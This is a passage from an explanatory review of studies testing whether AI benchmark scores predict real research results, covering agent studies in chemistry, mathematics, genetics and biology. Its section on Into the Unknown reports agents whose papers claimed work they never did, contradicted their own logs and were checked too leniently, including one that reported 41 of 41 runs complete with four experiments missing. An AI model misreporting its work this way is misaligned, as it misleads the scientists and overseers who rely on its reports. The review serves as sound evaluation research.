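Zhang and Li infer the use of evidence mainly from how answers change, whereas Ríos-García and colleagues also examined the steps agents took. They carried out more than 25,000 runs in eight domains, ranging from setting up molecular simulations to identifying unknown ions in a solution. For a sample of the runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each step as, for example, a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence or a change of belief, and linked the steps that depended on one another.

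In 68% of these records, the agent obtained a result and carried on without using it. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis that it never tested. In 26%, it revised a belief in response to contrary evidence. One agent, trying to work out the structure of a molecule, proposed a structure that should have produced a signal from six hydrogen atoms, but the measured signal came from three. The agent noted the discrepancy and submitted the structure anyway.

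The 26% is a share of all the records, including any in which the agent met no contrary evidence and had nothing to revise, so it doesn't mean that agents ignore three out of four refutations.

The 68% rate varied by domain. Agents left evidence unused most often (82%) where they mainly had to carry out a known procedure, and less often (60%) where they had to form and test hypotheses. Yet the best agents came close to full marks on some of the procedural tasks. Many results in a fixed procedure probably need no response, so some of this neglect is harmless. It becomes a problem when an agent moves to a question where the unexpected result is the important one, and you couldn't predict that problem from its score on the procedural tasks.

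Ríos-García and colleagues attribute these habits to the base model. Its reasoning ability also explained far more of the variation in success than the scaffold did. The domain and breadth of the task accounted for 30.1% of the explained variance. In another experiment, the researchers gave agents the opening steps of an earlier successful run. One or two steps improved results in the procedural domains, but in chemical identification and planning how to synthesize molecules, agents improved only when they received almost the entire solution.

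These figures may be out of date because the three base models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, all date from 2025 or earlier. The language model's labels were fairly dependable, agreeing with human labels 95.7% of the time on a sample of 25 records.

### Scoring the support for a claim

One response to these problems is to grade how well an agent supports its claim instead of whether it finds a known answer. *TruthInsightBench* does this with 40 tasks based on published studies in ten fields. The agent gets data and a neutral research goal, decides what to claim, and writes a report. A language model grades each claim on 29 items, such as whether the agent compared its result with a simple baseline. Only completed analyses count, so an agent gets no points for recommending a check it didn't run.

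Four coding agents, all using the same base model, scored between 58.4 and 60.3 out of 100, with no reliable difference between them. Their average scores on individual criteria varied far more.

| Criterion | Points available | Share earned by the four agents |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that a reader can trace and check | 45 | 78–81% |
| Novelty | 10 | 83–87% |
| Controls and rival explanations | 15 | 11–16% |
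| Robustness to changes in data or method | 15 | 9–14% |
| Support in independent data | 10 | under 1% |
| A stated way to prove the claim wrong | 5 | 29–33% |

An agent that scores near 60 overall has therefore documented its claim clearly but barely tried to disprove it. In one chemistry task, the curves contain sharp spikes that look like a new physical effect but could come from the method used to fill in values between measurements. A chemist would check whether the spikes remain under another method. The agents scored between 50.9 and 59.9 on this task, and they seldom ran such checks across the whole suite.

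The setup may have made the agents look worse than current systems are. They ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a mid-range model, with extended reasoning switched off, and each agent attempted each task once. Some tasks also supplied only one block of data, which partly explains the near-zero result for independent support. Nobody has yet compared the automated grades with those of human experts, but a few grading errors could not explain the large gap between documenting an analysis and challenging it.

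### Predictions and insight

*EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and scored accurate predictions and scientific insight separately. Its 26 problems come from six fields, including neuroscience and plasma physics. Each begins with observations that scientists have only partly explained. The agent runs experiments, mostly in simulators, and submits a mechanism as both a written explanation and a program.

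The program's predictions on unseen measurements determine the accuracy score. For the insight score, two language-model judges decide how many of 306 questions the mechanisms can answer. In a problem about Antarctic ice shelves, for instance, the mechanism should explain why ice deforms differently when squeezed than when stretched.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 47.4% on predictive accuracy, just below the 48.8% scored by human scientists' solutions. On insight, Astra scored 29.4%, Fable 42.4% and the human solutions 69.7%.

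The comparison with humans favors the humans, because Geng and colleagues drew some of the insight questions from the human scientists' own findings and gave each agent only four hours per problem. Neither objection applies to the comparison between Astra and Fable. The two agents had identical prediction scores but differed by 13 points on whether their mechanisms explained anything further, so the prediction score was a poor guide to how much the mechanisms explained.

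Even Fable's 42.4% may be too high. The judges could run extra experiments to work out what a mechanism implied, and without the simulators Fable's score fell to 22.7%. A fusion expert who reviewed its work on one reactor problem thought it was closer to a master's student's work than a researcher's. Fable recognised that one result might be a numerical artefact but didn't run the experiment that would have tested this. Kosmos had a similar weakness, with interpretations that were less reliable than its calculations.

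Agents do better when they know which insights to look for. When Geng and colleagues gave Fable the insight questions in advance on two problems, higher insight scores alone raised its combined score by about 33 points on one and 16 on the other. A researcher studying a new phenomenon can't give an agent such questions, because nobody yet knows what the right explanation will reveal.

None of the four studies measures later discoveries, though all of them limit what we can conclude from a test score. Zhang and Li did not follow Haiku and Sonnet into real projects to see whether the one with the higher EGA found more, though it seems reasonable to expect that an agent that follows surprising data and tests rival explanations will make more discoveries that hold up. *TruthInsightBench* warns that a high score is not a real-world discovery, which would need new data, new experiments and independent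 teams to confirm it.

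## Do test scores and research results rise together?

A few studies have given the same AI models both test questions and research tasks without an answer key. In mathematics, the model with the best test score was also the only one to solve any open problems. It scored 97.6% on the test and 3% on the open problems. In other fields the relation is looser. Models that do well on test questions about a topic sometimes fail at research on it, and some that do poorly on the questions succeed at the research. On the hardest research tasks, every model fails. Most of these studies measured test scores and research results at about the same time, so they can show whether the two rise together but not whether a score predicts a later discovery.

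### Questions tied to whole projects

*Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses one design to measure both test scores and research results. Experts in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics picked research projects that mattered to them and divided each into "scenarios", or recurring pieces of reasoning. For example, planning how to synthesise a molecule draws on scenarios about single reaction steps, reaction mechanisms and the products of a reaction. The experts then wrote or collected 1,125 questions for 43 scenarios.

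For the second measurement, Song and colleagues turned eight projects into search problems. A model proposes candidates, such as molecules or equations, and a program scores each one. The best candidates go back to the model, which alters and combines them for the next round. Song and colleagues ran the projects mainly with GPT-5, a version of GPT-5 without extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1.

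| Project | Models' performance on related questions | Result of the project |
|---|---|---|
| Find the equation that governs a set of data | Good at algebra | GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 came closest, and the models did far better than a standard program |
| Find the lowest-energy arrangement of interacting magnetic spins | Poor at quantum information and condensed-matter physics | Most models did no better than a simple evolutionary algorithm |
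| Find metal complexes whose electrons shift easily in an electric field | Poor at predicting the properties of metal complexes | Three models found the best of 1.37 million candidates within 100 proposals |
| Plan a synthesis route with several steps | Good at single reaction steps | The models did no better than traditional software |

Results on the first two projects fit the question scores, but those on the last two didn't. Song and colleagues conclude that question scores "only partially predict" how well a model does on a project.

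The success with metal complexes makes sense given how the search works. The program scores every proposal, so a model doesn't have to predict a complex's properties in advance. It only has to be roughly right about which changes will help. A bad guess uses up one proposal out of a hundred, whereas a model gets only one try at a test question.

This exception is also weaker evidence against question scores than it looks. The questions covered oxidation states, spin states and redox potentials, while the search was for a different property. The low scores are also imprecise because they come from only 18 questions, ten on metal complexes and eight on redox potentials.

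The failure on synthesis routes is more worrying. GPT-5 scored 0.85 on the retrosynthesis questions, many of which listed a sensible way to break up a molecule among implausible ones. In the project, it had to write out every step in SMILES, a text notation for molecules, and one invalid step makes the whole route invalid. Even if a model got each step right 85% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get only 44% of five-step routes right. GPT-4o, an older model, did best on this project, mainly because the newer models wrote more invalid SMILES.

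The table mostly compares fields, so it helps more with deciding where to use a model than with choosing between models. No model led on all eight projects, and DeepSeek-R1 was in the top two on nearly every project where reasoning helped, despite slightly lower question scores. The leading models also tend to do well and badly on the same scenarios, so their scores do little to distinguish them.

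Song and colleagues judged the outcome of every project by calculation and tested none of the results in a laboratory. For the metal complexes, they already knew the best possible value. Their projects are therefore closer to the simulated worlds described earlier than to real discovery.

### Solved and unsolved problems in mathematics

In mathematics, a computer can easily check a formal proof, so researchers can test models on problems that nobody has solved. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, tests models on both solved and unsolved problems.

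FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of very hard problems with known answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro, from 2025, solved six of 48 problems (13%). Epoch later corrected the test, leaving 43 problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), from the technology outlet QbitAI, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set. OpenAI, which makes Astra, funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the earlier 48 problems and their solutions, which is a reason to treat the score with caution.

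The other test, FrontierMath Erdős, has 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős, all of which were open in August 2026. Adamczewski and Bloom write in *FrontierMath Erdős* that Bloom chose only conjectures whose resolution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A model gets one attempt at each, with a $300 budget, a 72-hour limit and no internet access. It has to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language for formal proofs.

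Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Astra solved two of the 68 problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. One of the two results concerns colouring the points of a network so that linked points always have different colours. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that a network could need infinitely many colours even if every finite piece of it came very close to needing only two. Astra proved that three colours always suffice if "very close" is defined strictly enough.

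#### Which model did best

The difference between two successes and none could easily be luck. A result of 2 out of 68 is compatible with a true success rate from about 1% to 10%, and 0 out of 68 with a rate of up to about 5%. But Astra does seem to be better at these two problems, because it solved them again in all eight of Epoch's repeat attempts, for less than $300 each time, while the other four models had failed on both.

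It is less certain that a test score would have identified Astra as the best. Epoch AI's *AI in math* gives Astra a record 170 on an index of mathematics tests. So the model with the top score was also the only one to solve anything, but with five models that would happen by chance one time in five. The choice of test also matters, because Fable 5.1 led Astra by 167 to 164 on Epoch's index of software engineering tests. The other four models solved nothing, so their results can't show whether higher test scores predict better research results among them.

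#### How many problems it solved

Nobody could have worked out the 3% from the 97.6%. The number of solved problems also depends heavily on what Epoch counted and how much it spent.

| What counts as solved | Number solved |
|---|---|
| Astra, one attempt per conjecture, $300 limit | 2 of 68 (3%) |
| The same attempts with a $405 limit | 3 of 68 (4%) |
| Astra, all of Epoch's attempts, over $220,000 in total | 5 of 68 (7%) |
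| Anyone, by any method, by 29 October 2026 | 17 of 68 (25%) |

The second row comes from a pricing error. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch's software used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half as high. Astra's attempts therefore cost well over the $300 limit, and in one of them it disproved a third conjecture for $405. Adamczewski and Bloom left that result out of the score. If the limit had been about a third higher, the result would have counted and the score would have been 50% higher.

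More money didn't always help. Epoch made 172 attempts at 56 of the conjectures that Astra never solved. But Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the test's results page, lists many more solutions from OpenAI's October release of over 700 proofs. These solutions aren't comparable with the 3%, because the page counts solutions by people or by any model, on any budget.

The drop from 97.6% to 3% has several possible causes. The Erdős conjectures had no known solution, are probably much harder, and require a formal proof. Writing a formal proof can be so much work that a model could find a correct argument and still score zero. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, its ordinary proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version was 1.2 million lines because Lean's library lacked a result that the proof relied on.

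Adamczewski and Bloom also describe First Proof, a project that helps separate these causes. In its second round, mathematicians supplied ten problems that they had solved but never published. Four AI systems wrote ordinary proofs, and expert referees passed at least one answer for seven of the problems. So AI systems can often solve a problem whose answer isn't in their training text, if a specialist has already found a short proof. This suggests that the Erdős scores are low mainly because the conjectures are hard or because formal proofs are laborious. But the seven out of ten combines the best answers of four systems, so it isn't the success rate of any one system.

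Mathematics may also be an unusually favourable field. Bisht and colleagues point out that a proof assistant checks a proof within seconds, while trying to synthesise a material can take months and give a result that someone still has to interpret. An agent that succeeds by trying many ideas and checking each one will lose much of its advantage when every check takes months.

### Follow-up papers for working scientists

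Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, tested agents on open problems in fields that have nothing like Lean. Scientists wrote down the conditions for success in advance. Ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. One follow-up is to find how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output becomes useless. An agent received the original paper, its code and data, and the full list of conditions, and had to produce a new paper with code and logs. It had no time limit.

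An automated judge checked whether each submission was honest (its claims had to match its code and logs), complete and good enough for the scientist. Nine agents each attempted all 15 problems. None of the 135 submissions passed all three checks, and only 21 passed the honesty check. The most common faults were a mismatch between the paper and its code (90 submissions), numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence (85) and claims of work the agent never did (68).

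The zero is partly due to strict grading, because a submission failed if it missed a single condition. In 128 cases, the submission lacked a required file or record, such as a plan dated before the experiments. The judge faulted 83 submissions for missing the scientific targets, so as many as 52 others may have reached them and failed for other reasons.

Since every agent scored zero overall, only the share of conditions that each one met can separate them.

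| Agent | Conditions for the follow-up met | Honesty conditions met | Submissions that passed the honesty check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 83.6% | 97.8% | 11 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.0% | 90.4% | 4 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.9% | 88.7% | 6 of 15 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 71.0% | 66.5% | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.8% | 59.5% | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 60.2% | 65.3% | 0 of 15 |
| Kimi K3 | 52.9% | 57.4% | 0 of 15 |
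| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.8% | 64.7% | 0 of 15 |
| GLM-5.3 | 44.3% | 54.4% | 0 of 15 |

Astra, Sol and Opus 4.8 rank in the same order on the conditions for the follow-up as they did on GeneBench-Pro, the suite of simulated genetics problems. Opus 5 beats Opus 4.8 on these conditions, although it scored lower on BixBench3. Newer models generally do better than older ones from the same company, as they do on most tests. This is some evidence that research work improves along with test scores, but research work is also measured here by a rubric score, and nobody has confirmed any of the findings in these papers.

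GPT-6 Astra, which came first, was also the judge. Lee and colleagues ran it four times on each submission and required a majority, which reduces random errors but wouldn't remove any bias towards its own way of working. Opus 5.5's second place suggests that the judge wasn't simply biased towards OpenAI's models.

Fable 5 and Sol are only four points apart on the conditions for the follow-up, but 22 points apart on honesty. Six of Sol's papers passed the honesty check, and none of Fable 5's did. A test that grades only final answers would probably score the two similarly, but the difference in honesty would matter a lot to a scientist who had to rely on their papers.

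Many of the failures came from agents checking their own work too leniently. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 submissions and found lenient checking in 58 of them. In one case, Fable 5 planned a set of experiments at two settings but scheduled some of them at only one. It then based its program for checking completion on the incomplete schedule, so the program reported 41 of 41 runs complete when four planned experiments were missing.

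### Papers graded by the original authors

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave an agent the research question from each of two unpublished machine-learning papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading conference. One of each paper's authors then reviewed the agent's answer like a conference submission. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data fall outside what a model for tabular data can handle reliably.

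The agent ran on Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing time for experiments. The reviewers scored one of its two papers 2 out of 6 ("reject") and the other 1 ("strong reject").

The agent did the engineering well. It fixed broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled finished papers, with human help on only a few practical matters. Eleven of the researchers' colleagues had predicted how it would do, and nine of them expected it to get stuck on errors it couldn't resolve.

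Its research judgement was much worse. On the personas question, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. On the other question, it tried six statistics, none of which worked, and concluded that no signal from inside the model would help. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this a "huge leap". Coding tasks could have predicted how well the agent handled the engineering, but they wouldn't have tested the decisions that made the papers fail.

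Scores from AI reviewers were also an unreliable guide. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an outside tool, recommended accepting early drafts. The agent's own reviewer never did, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agent mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing its approach. Its reviewer was right about both papers, but both were bad, so we can't tell whether it would recognise a good one.

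Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and had already answered the same questions in their own way. This could have lowered a paper's score by a point or two, but it probably doesn't explain scores this low. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold and saw nearly all the same failures.

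Kirgis and colleagues read the agent's logs and code and found no sign that it had hidden or misrepresented results. This seems to conflict with *Into the Unknown*, in which Lee and colleagues report that the same model, Opus 4.8, failed the honesty check on all 15 papers. The findings may differ largely because the two teams defined honesty differently. Lee and colleagues failed a paper for any mismatch with its code, including careless ones, while Kirgis and colleagues looked for attempts to make results seem better than they were.

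### Co-Scientist's ranking of its own ideas

Google's Co-Scientist produces hypotheses and ranks them itself. Like Robin, it compares them in pairs, partly through simulated debates, and turns the results into Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess. If these ratings predicted laboratory results, researchers could use them to decide which hypotheses to test first.

*Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis et al., 2025) compared the ratings with accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Answers with higher ratings were more often correct, and picking the top-rated answer to each question gave an accuracy of 78.4%. So the ratings give some indication of which answers are right, at least for questions whose answers are already known.

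The laboratory evidence is harder to interpret. Some of the drugs that Co-Scientist proposed for acute myeloid leukaemia slowed the growth of leukaemia cells in a dish. Its top-ranked explanation of how certain pieces of DNA spread between bacteria also matched a result that another group had found but not yet published. These successes for highly ranked ideas are encouraging, but experts helped choose which drugs to test and, as with Robin, there is no similar group of low-ranked drugs for comparison.

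Gottweis and colleagues also found that the best ratings on open research goals kept rising as Co-Scientist used more computing time. Co-Scientist gave these ratings itself, so the rise shows only that it rated its later ideas above its earlier ones.

### Two tests of the same skill with opposite results

Two tests that seem to measure the same ability can give very different impressions of an agent. In CORE-Bench Hard, the agent must reproduce the results of published papers using the original code, and work out for itself how to install and run that code. Nadgir and colleagues' best agents scored close to 100% on tasks of this kind.

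*ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) sets 111 tasks based on 20 astrophysics papers. The agent gets each paper's data and its text with the key numbers removed, but has to write the code itself. The easiest tasks, such as counting the stars in a catalogue that meet four criteria, would take an expert a few minutes. The hardest would take several weeks and include rebuilding a program that calculates gravitational forces. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, averaged 22%, though the paper's abstract puts the best score below 20%.

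Judging by one test, agents can almost always reproduce published research, but judging by the other, they rarely can. Part of the gap is because Ye and colleagues tested models from 2025, while Nadgir and colleagues tested newer ones. Most of the rest probably comes from the code, since getting someone else's program to run is a very different job from writing one based on a paper's description.

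Ye and colleagues believe that success at replication is "likely predictive" of how reliable an agent will be in real research. This is plausible, but they don't test it. It also can't be true of both tests in the same way, since scores of 20% on one and nearly 100% on the other can't both mean that an agent is ready for the same work.

### Novices in a laboratory

Hands-on work adds another difficulty. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, but only half could also use language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which the researchers had chosen based on the models' results on biology tests. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on standard laboratory tasks, including growing cells and assembling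 DNA.

Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). With so few completions, the trial couldn't measure the models' effect precisely. The result is compatible with the models cutting the success rate to a quarter, multiplying it by 2.6, or having any effect in between.

Other results were more favourable to the models. Of the people who had them, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those who didn't, though this difference could be due to chance. The group with models also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. They estimated from all the tasks together that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but they planned this analysis only after seeing the data. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may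 not have helped at all.

The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often suggested wrong sequences and reagents for assembling DNA, and beginners were unlikely to notice. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Good scores on written biology questions evidently didn't guarantee useful help in the lab.

This trial measured how much a model helps a beginner with established procedures, not whether an agent can discover something. An expert might have caught the wrong sequences and got more out of the same models. The trial also used the best models available in mid-2025, before most of the rise in scores on data-analysis tests such as BixBench. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes.

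## Why can announced discoveries not serve as the check?

Few studies measure test scores and research results together, and comparing each system's test score with its number of announced discoveries is not a reliable substitute. Developers rarely say how many attempts lie behind a success, so readers usually cannot turn the count into a success rate. Even if developers reported their attempts, it would often be unclear which system deserves the credit, how much people contributed and whether the finding is true.

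### Successes without a count of attempts

Edison Scientific announced seven discoveries by Kosmos, each from a single run, but Mitchener and colleagues don't say how many runs Edison picked them from. The success rate would be 35% if there were 20 runs, but only 1.4% if there were 500.

The number of attempts also affects how credible each success is. Suppose a false hypothesis has a one in twenty chance of passing its statistical test by luck. If a developer ran 500 tests, each on a different false hypothesis, about 25 would pass, and the developer could announce the seven most attractive. If seven passed in only 20 runs, at least one would almost certainly be true, because the chance of seven or more false hypotheses passing by luck is about 1 in 30,000. A reader who sees only the seven successes can't tell these situations apart. Further checks in independent data help only if the developer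 also reports the checks that failed.

The success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. A Kosmos run ends with three or four reports, each describing a possible discovery, so 20 runs would produce 60 to 80 reports. Seven successes would be 35% of the runs but 9% to 12% of the reports.

Even a full count of attempts wouldn't give the share of valid findings, because developers don't follow up everything. The length of a list depends on three quantities:

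announced discoveries = attempts × share that are valid × share of the valid ones that the developer confirms and announces

If a developer announces seven discoveries from 500 attempts, 1.4% of the results could have been valid and all of them announced, or 14% could equally have been valid and the developer had time to confirm only a tenth of those. FutureHouse, for example, reports no experiments on the hundred drugs that Robin proposed for ten other diseases. The number of announced discoveries can also grow just because developers spend more on runs and laboratory work. Test scores have risen over the same years, so scores and announcements would appear related even if the share of valid findings had never changed.

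Anthropic gave more detail than most when it announced, in September 2026, that agents running on its Claude models had found an unknown enzyme system in viruses. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 agents found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme. The agents selected 3,500 and then narrowed these to 20, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Anthropic announced one, which is one in 20, one in 3,500 or one in 200,000, depending on which stage the count starts from. None of these is a success rate unless someone also finds out what the other candidates do. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes the result as coming from one of the company's first research programmes, so a full count would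 have to include the others.

Outsiders can seldom reconstruct the missing attempts. Ding and colleagues examined 24 research agents, most of them for machine-learning research, and found that 83% had public code. Only 38% had execution traces or random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices), which are needed to reproduce a particular run. With the code alone, a reader can start new runs but can't see how many runs the developer discarded.

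Those discarded runs may be valuable in themselves. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which Raccuglia and colleagues trained a model on unpublished failed attempts to make crystals. The model beat experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new compounds of the same family.

### Scores for one system, discoveries by another

Edison makes both Kosmos and BixBench3, but Koch and colleagues list only 20 base models on the BixBench3 leaderboard, and Kosmos is not included. The models that proposed and ranked Robin's drugs aren't on it either. Edison had already replaced the version of Kosmos that made the seven discoveries by the time BixBench3 came out in August 2026. Anyone pairing those discoveries with a BixBench3 score would have to use another system's score.

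A single good tool can change a score enormously, even though Bisht and colleagues argue that better scaffolds won't fix the weaknesses of current agents. A borrowed score might be good enough if scores depended almost entirely on the base model.

Luebbert, who builds software for tracking viral outbreaks, describes an example in a post for Anthropic. Her team asked six agents to retrieve virus sequences from a public database, using 120 requests whose answers people had checked by hand. The agents' average accuracy ranged from 16.9% to 91.3%. The team then gave them gget virus, a program that applies the database's complicated filters correctly, and every agent scored above 90%. In a project where this program was available, the weakest agent might have done nearly as well as the strongest, even though their scores without it would have predicted a large difference.

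Luebbert's results also show how much one agent can vary between runs. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4 was given the same request for Ebola sequences three times and returned 106, 15 and 5 sequences, when the correct number was 266. Researchers use these sequences to estimate when an outbreak began. One incomplete set put the start of the 2014 West African epidemic in 1922. Another put it in April 2014 instead of January, a date a reader could easily have believed. A discovery announced from one run is therefore weak evidence of what the same agent would usually find.

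### Who found the enzyme system?

An agent usually takes a test alone, while people contribute to a discovery in ways that are hard to reconstruct afterwards. Anthropic's enzyme announcement led to a public dispute about what people had contributed.

Anthropic's scientists were looking for new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA and have many uses in biotechnology. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that they gave the agents five examples and left them to write their own search software. One agent noticed an odd pattern in the DNA of jumbo phages, which are unusually large viruses that infect bacteria. The gene for a reverse transcriptase sat next to a row of repeated DNA units, each about 200 letters long, and a gene for an unknown partner protein. Biologists first noticed CRISPR, the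 bacterial system behind today's gene-editing tools, because of a similar pattern of repeats. Anthropic called its find array-associated reverse transcriptases (ARTs).

The agents also retrieved data from a 2022 experiment on infected bacteria and found that the repeats produce large amounts of RNA. According to Anthropic, people gave the initial instructions and did the laboratory experiments, while the agents decided which leads to follow.

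Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, replied that his group had been studying the same systems, which he nicknamed "jumbotrons", since he came across them in 2022. The group hadn't published its findings, but he had shared drafts of his dissertation and a paper on jumbotrons with Claude while using it for his work. His group had also analysed the same 2022 data a year before the announcement and told Claude the results. Mestre worried that Anthropic had used this material to train later models. He thought it unlikely that agents could have found the systems so quickly without help, because the systems are rare and their RNA genes look much like random sequence, but he acknowledged that coincidences happen and that he couldn't be sure.

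Anthropic answered that it hadn't trained Claude on any users' conversations and its biology team had no access to them. It said it knew of no earlier publication describing the ART system. It conceded that other researchers had already identified the enzyme itself, as NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports, but claimed credit for recognising the repeats and the partner protein beside it. Mestre said his group had found those too, more than a year earlier.

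The evidence that Mestre was first is good. The New York Times, whose article The Irish Times carried, reviewed messages and figures documenting his research. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, said that he and others in the field had known about these systems for years. There is no comparable evidence that Mestre's work reached the agents. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues), the preprint from Anthropic's laboratory, reports that the session transcripts show Claude recognising the repeats while reading the DNA directly, and links this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This makes an independent find more plausible, since the model wouldn't need to have heard of jumbotrons to notice a repeat. But a transcript can't show why a model considered one candidate more interesting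 than another, and training on related material could have influenced that.

The information could also have come from a public source. ReNegade Therapeutics, a company Mestre had advised, filed a patent in 2023 that covered these enzymes among others. Patent applications usually become public after about 18 months, so part of the work may have been available for training without the use of any private conversation. It is unclear from the news reports whether the filing mentions the repeats, which would matter a lot here.

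A person compiling a list of discoveries would have to choose between these accounts. If the agents found ARTs without help, they showed real research ability, but the finding wasn't new to specialists. If Mestre's material guided them, even indirectly, the finding partly reflects his ability. The same announcement could count as a discovery by Claude, a rediscovery, or a result shared with a doctoral student. A similar dispute followed OpenAI's claim to have solved a long-standing mathematics problem, when a leading mathematician pointed out that he had been using the company's AI to work on it.

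### Late and uneven confirmation

Nobody yet knows what ARTs do. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota, who wasn't involved in the work, told Scripps News that the results were very interesting but preliminary and didn't demonstrate gene editing. It may take years to settle whether the announced discovery counts as a validated finding, and by then Anthropic will have replaced the models that made it.

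Bisht and colleagues describe a much slower case. In 1982 Dan Shechtman saw a diffraction pattern that crystallographers considered impossible. Other scientists were hostile to the finding for several years, and Shechtman received the Nobel Prize 29 years after his observation. A study that checked claims two years after publication would have counted his claim as a failure.

Confirmation can also weaken with time. A-Lab, an automated laboratory, was reported to have made dozens of inorganic compounds. Ding and colleagues note that critics later questioned how the compounds had been identified, and therefore whether the lab had made them.

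Researchers have had longer to test GNoME, Google's crystal-predicting system, than to test the agents discussed here. When Google's paper appeared, other researchers had already made 736 of GNoME's 2.2 million predicted structures, or 0.03%. If all 736 were among the 384,870 listed as stable, they make up 0.19% of that list. Chemists can't have tried to make more than a small fraction of the rest, so neither figure is a success rate. Even at one month per synthesis, one laboratory would need about 32,000 years to make all the stable structures.

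The 736 materials are strong evidence that some of GNoME's predictions were right, but probably not its most original ones, since chemists had made these materials without its help. Cheetham and Seshadri similarly doubted the originality of the stable structures in general, because every one they sampled matched a known type. A list of only confirmed predictions will tend to favour those closest to what people already knew. For example, Robin's best-supported claim was also its least new.

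Even in mathematics, where discoveries should be easiest to count, a single total can combine claims with very different levels of confirmation. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that many came with Lean proofs, and that OpenAI warned of possible errors in the others.

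Some of the results soon appeared among the solutions on Epoch AI's page for its Erdős test. But calculating a success rate also requires the number of problems the model had attempted, and outsiders couldn't test a model that OpenAI hadn't released.

### Who picks the problems and the judges

The developer of an agent usually decides what it works on, and has good reason to prefer problems where success is easy to demonstrate. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* observes that most of the recent discoveries made with AI are in areas where verification is relatively fast. Even if test scores predicted discoveries in those areas, they might not do so in the search for new battery materials, for example, where every check is slow.

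Scientists who use AI seem to make similar choices. Bisht and colleagues cite Hao and colleagues, who studied 41.3 million papers and found that scientists using AI published about three times as many papers as others. They also found that AI adoption was associated with a 4.63% narrower range of topics. Bisht and colleagues attribute the narrowing to a preference for questions with plenty of data and a number to optimise. The study covered many kinds of AI tools, so it is only indirect evidence about agents.

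Developers also influence who comments on a result. Anthropic released a statement by Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, who called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" and worth further study. His view is compatible with Engelhart's, but a company can choose which opinions to include in its announcement and whether to announce a result at all. The commercial stakes are high, since shares in gene-editing companies fell after the ART announcement.

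Even a fair list of announced discoveries might mostly measure which developers could afford to test their models' ideas. Bisht and colleagues gave 12 leading models from four providers the same hypothesis-writing tasks in two scientific fields, and their answers converged on similar ideas. If several models would propose the same drug, the credit goes to the model whose developer tests it in a laboratory first. The other models get none, though they may be just as good at proposing hypotheses.

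### What a single success can establish

Defenders of these announcements can reply that a single verified discovery shows an agent can make one, even if nobody reports how many attempts failed. For example, AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best was 49, using a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969. Anyone can verify the new method with algebra, and it is correct regardless of how many other problems AlphaEvolve failed to solve.

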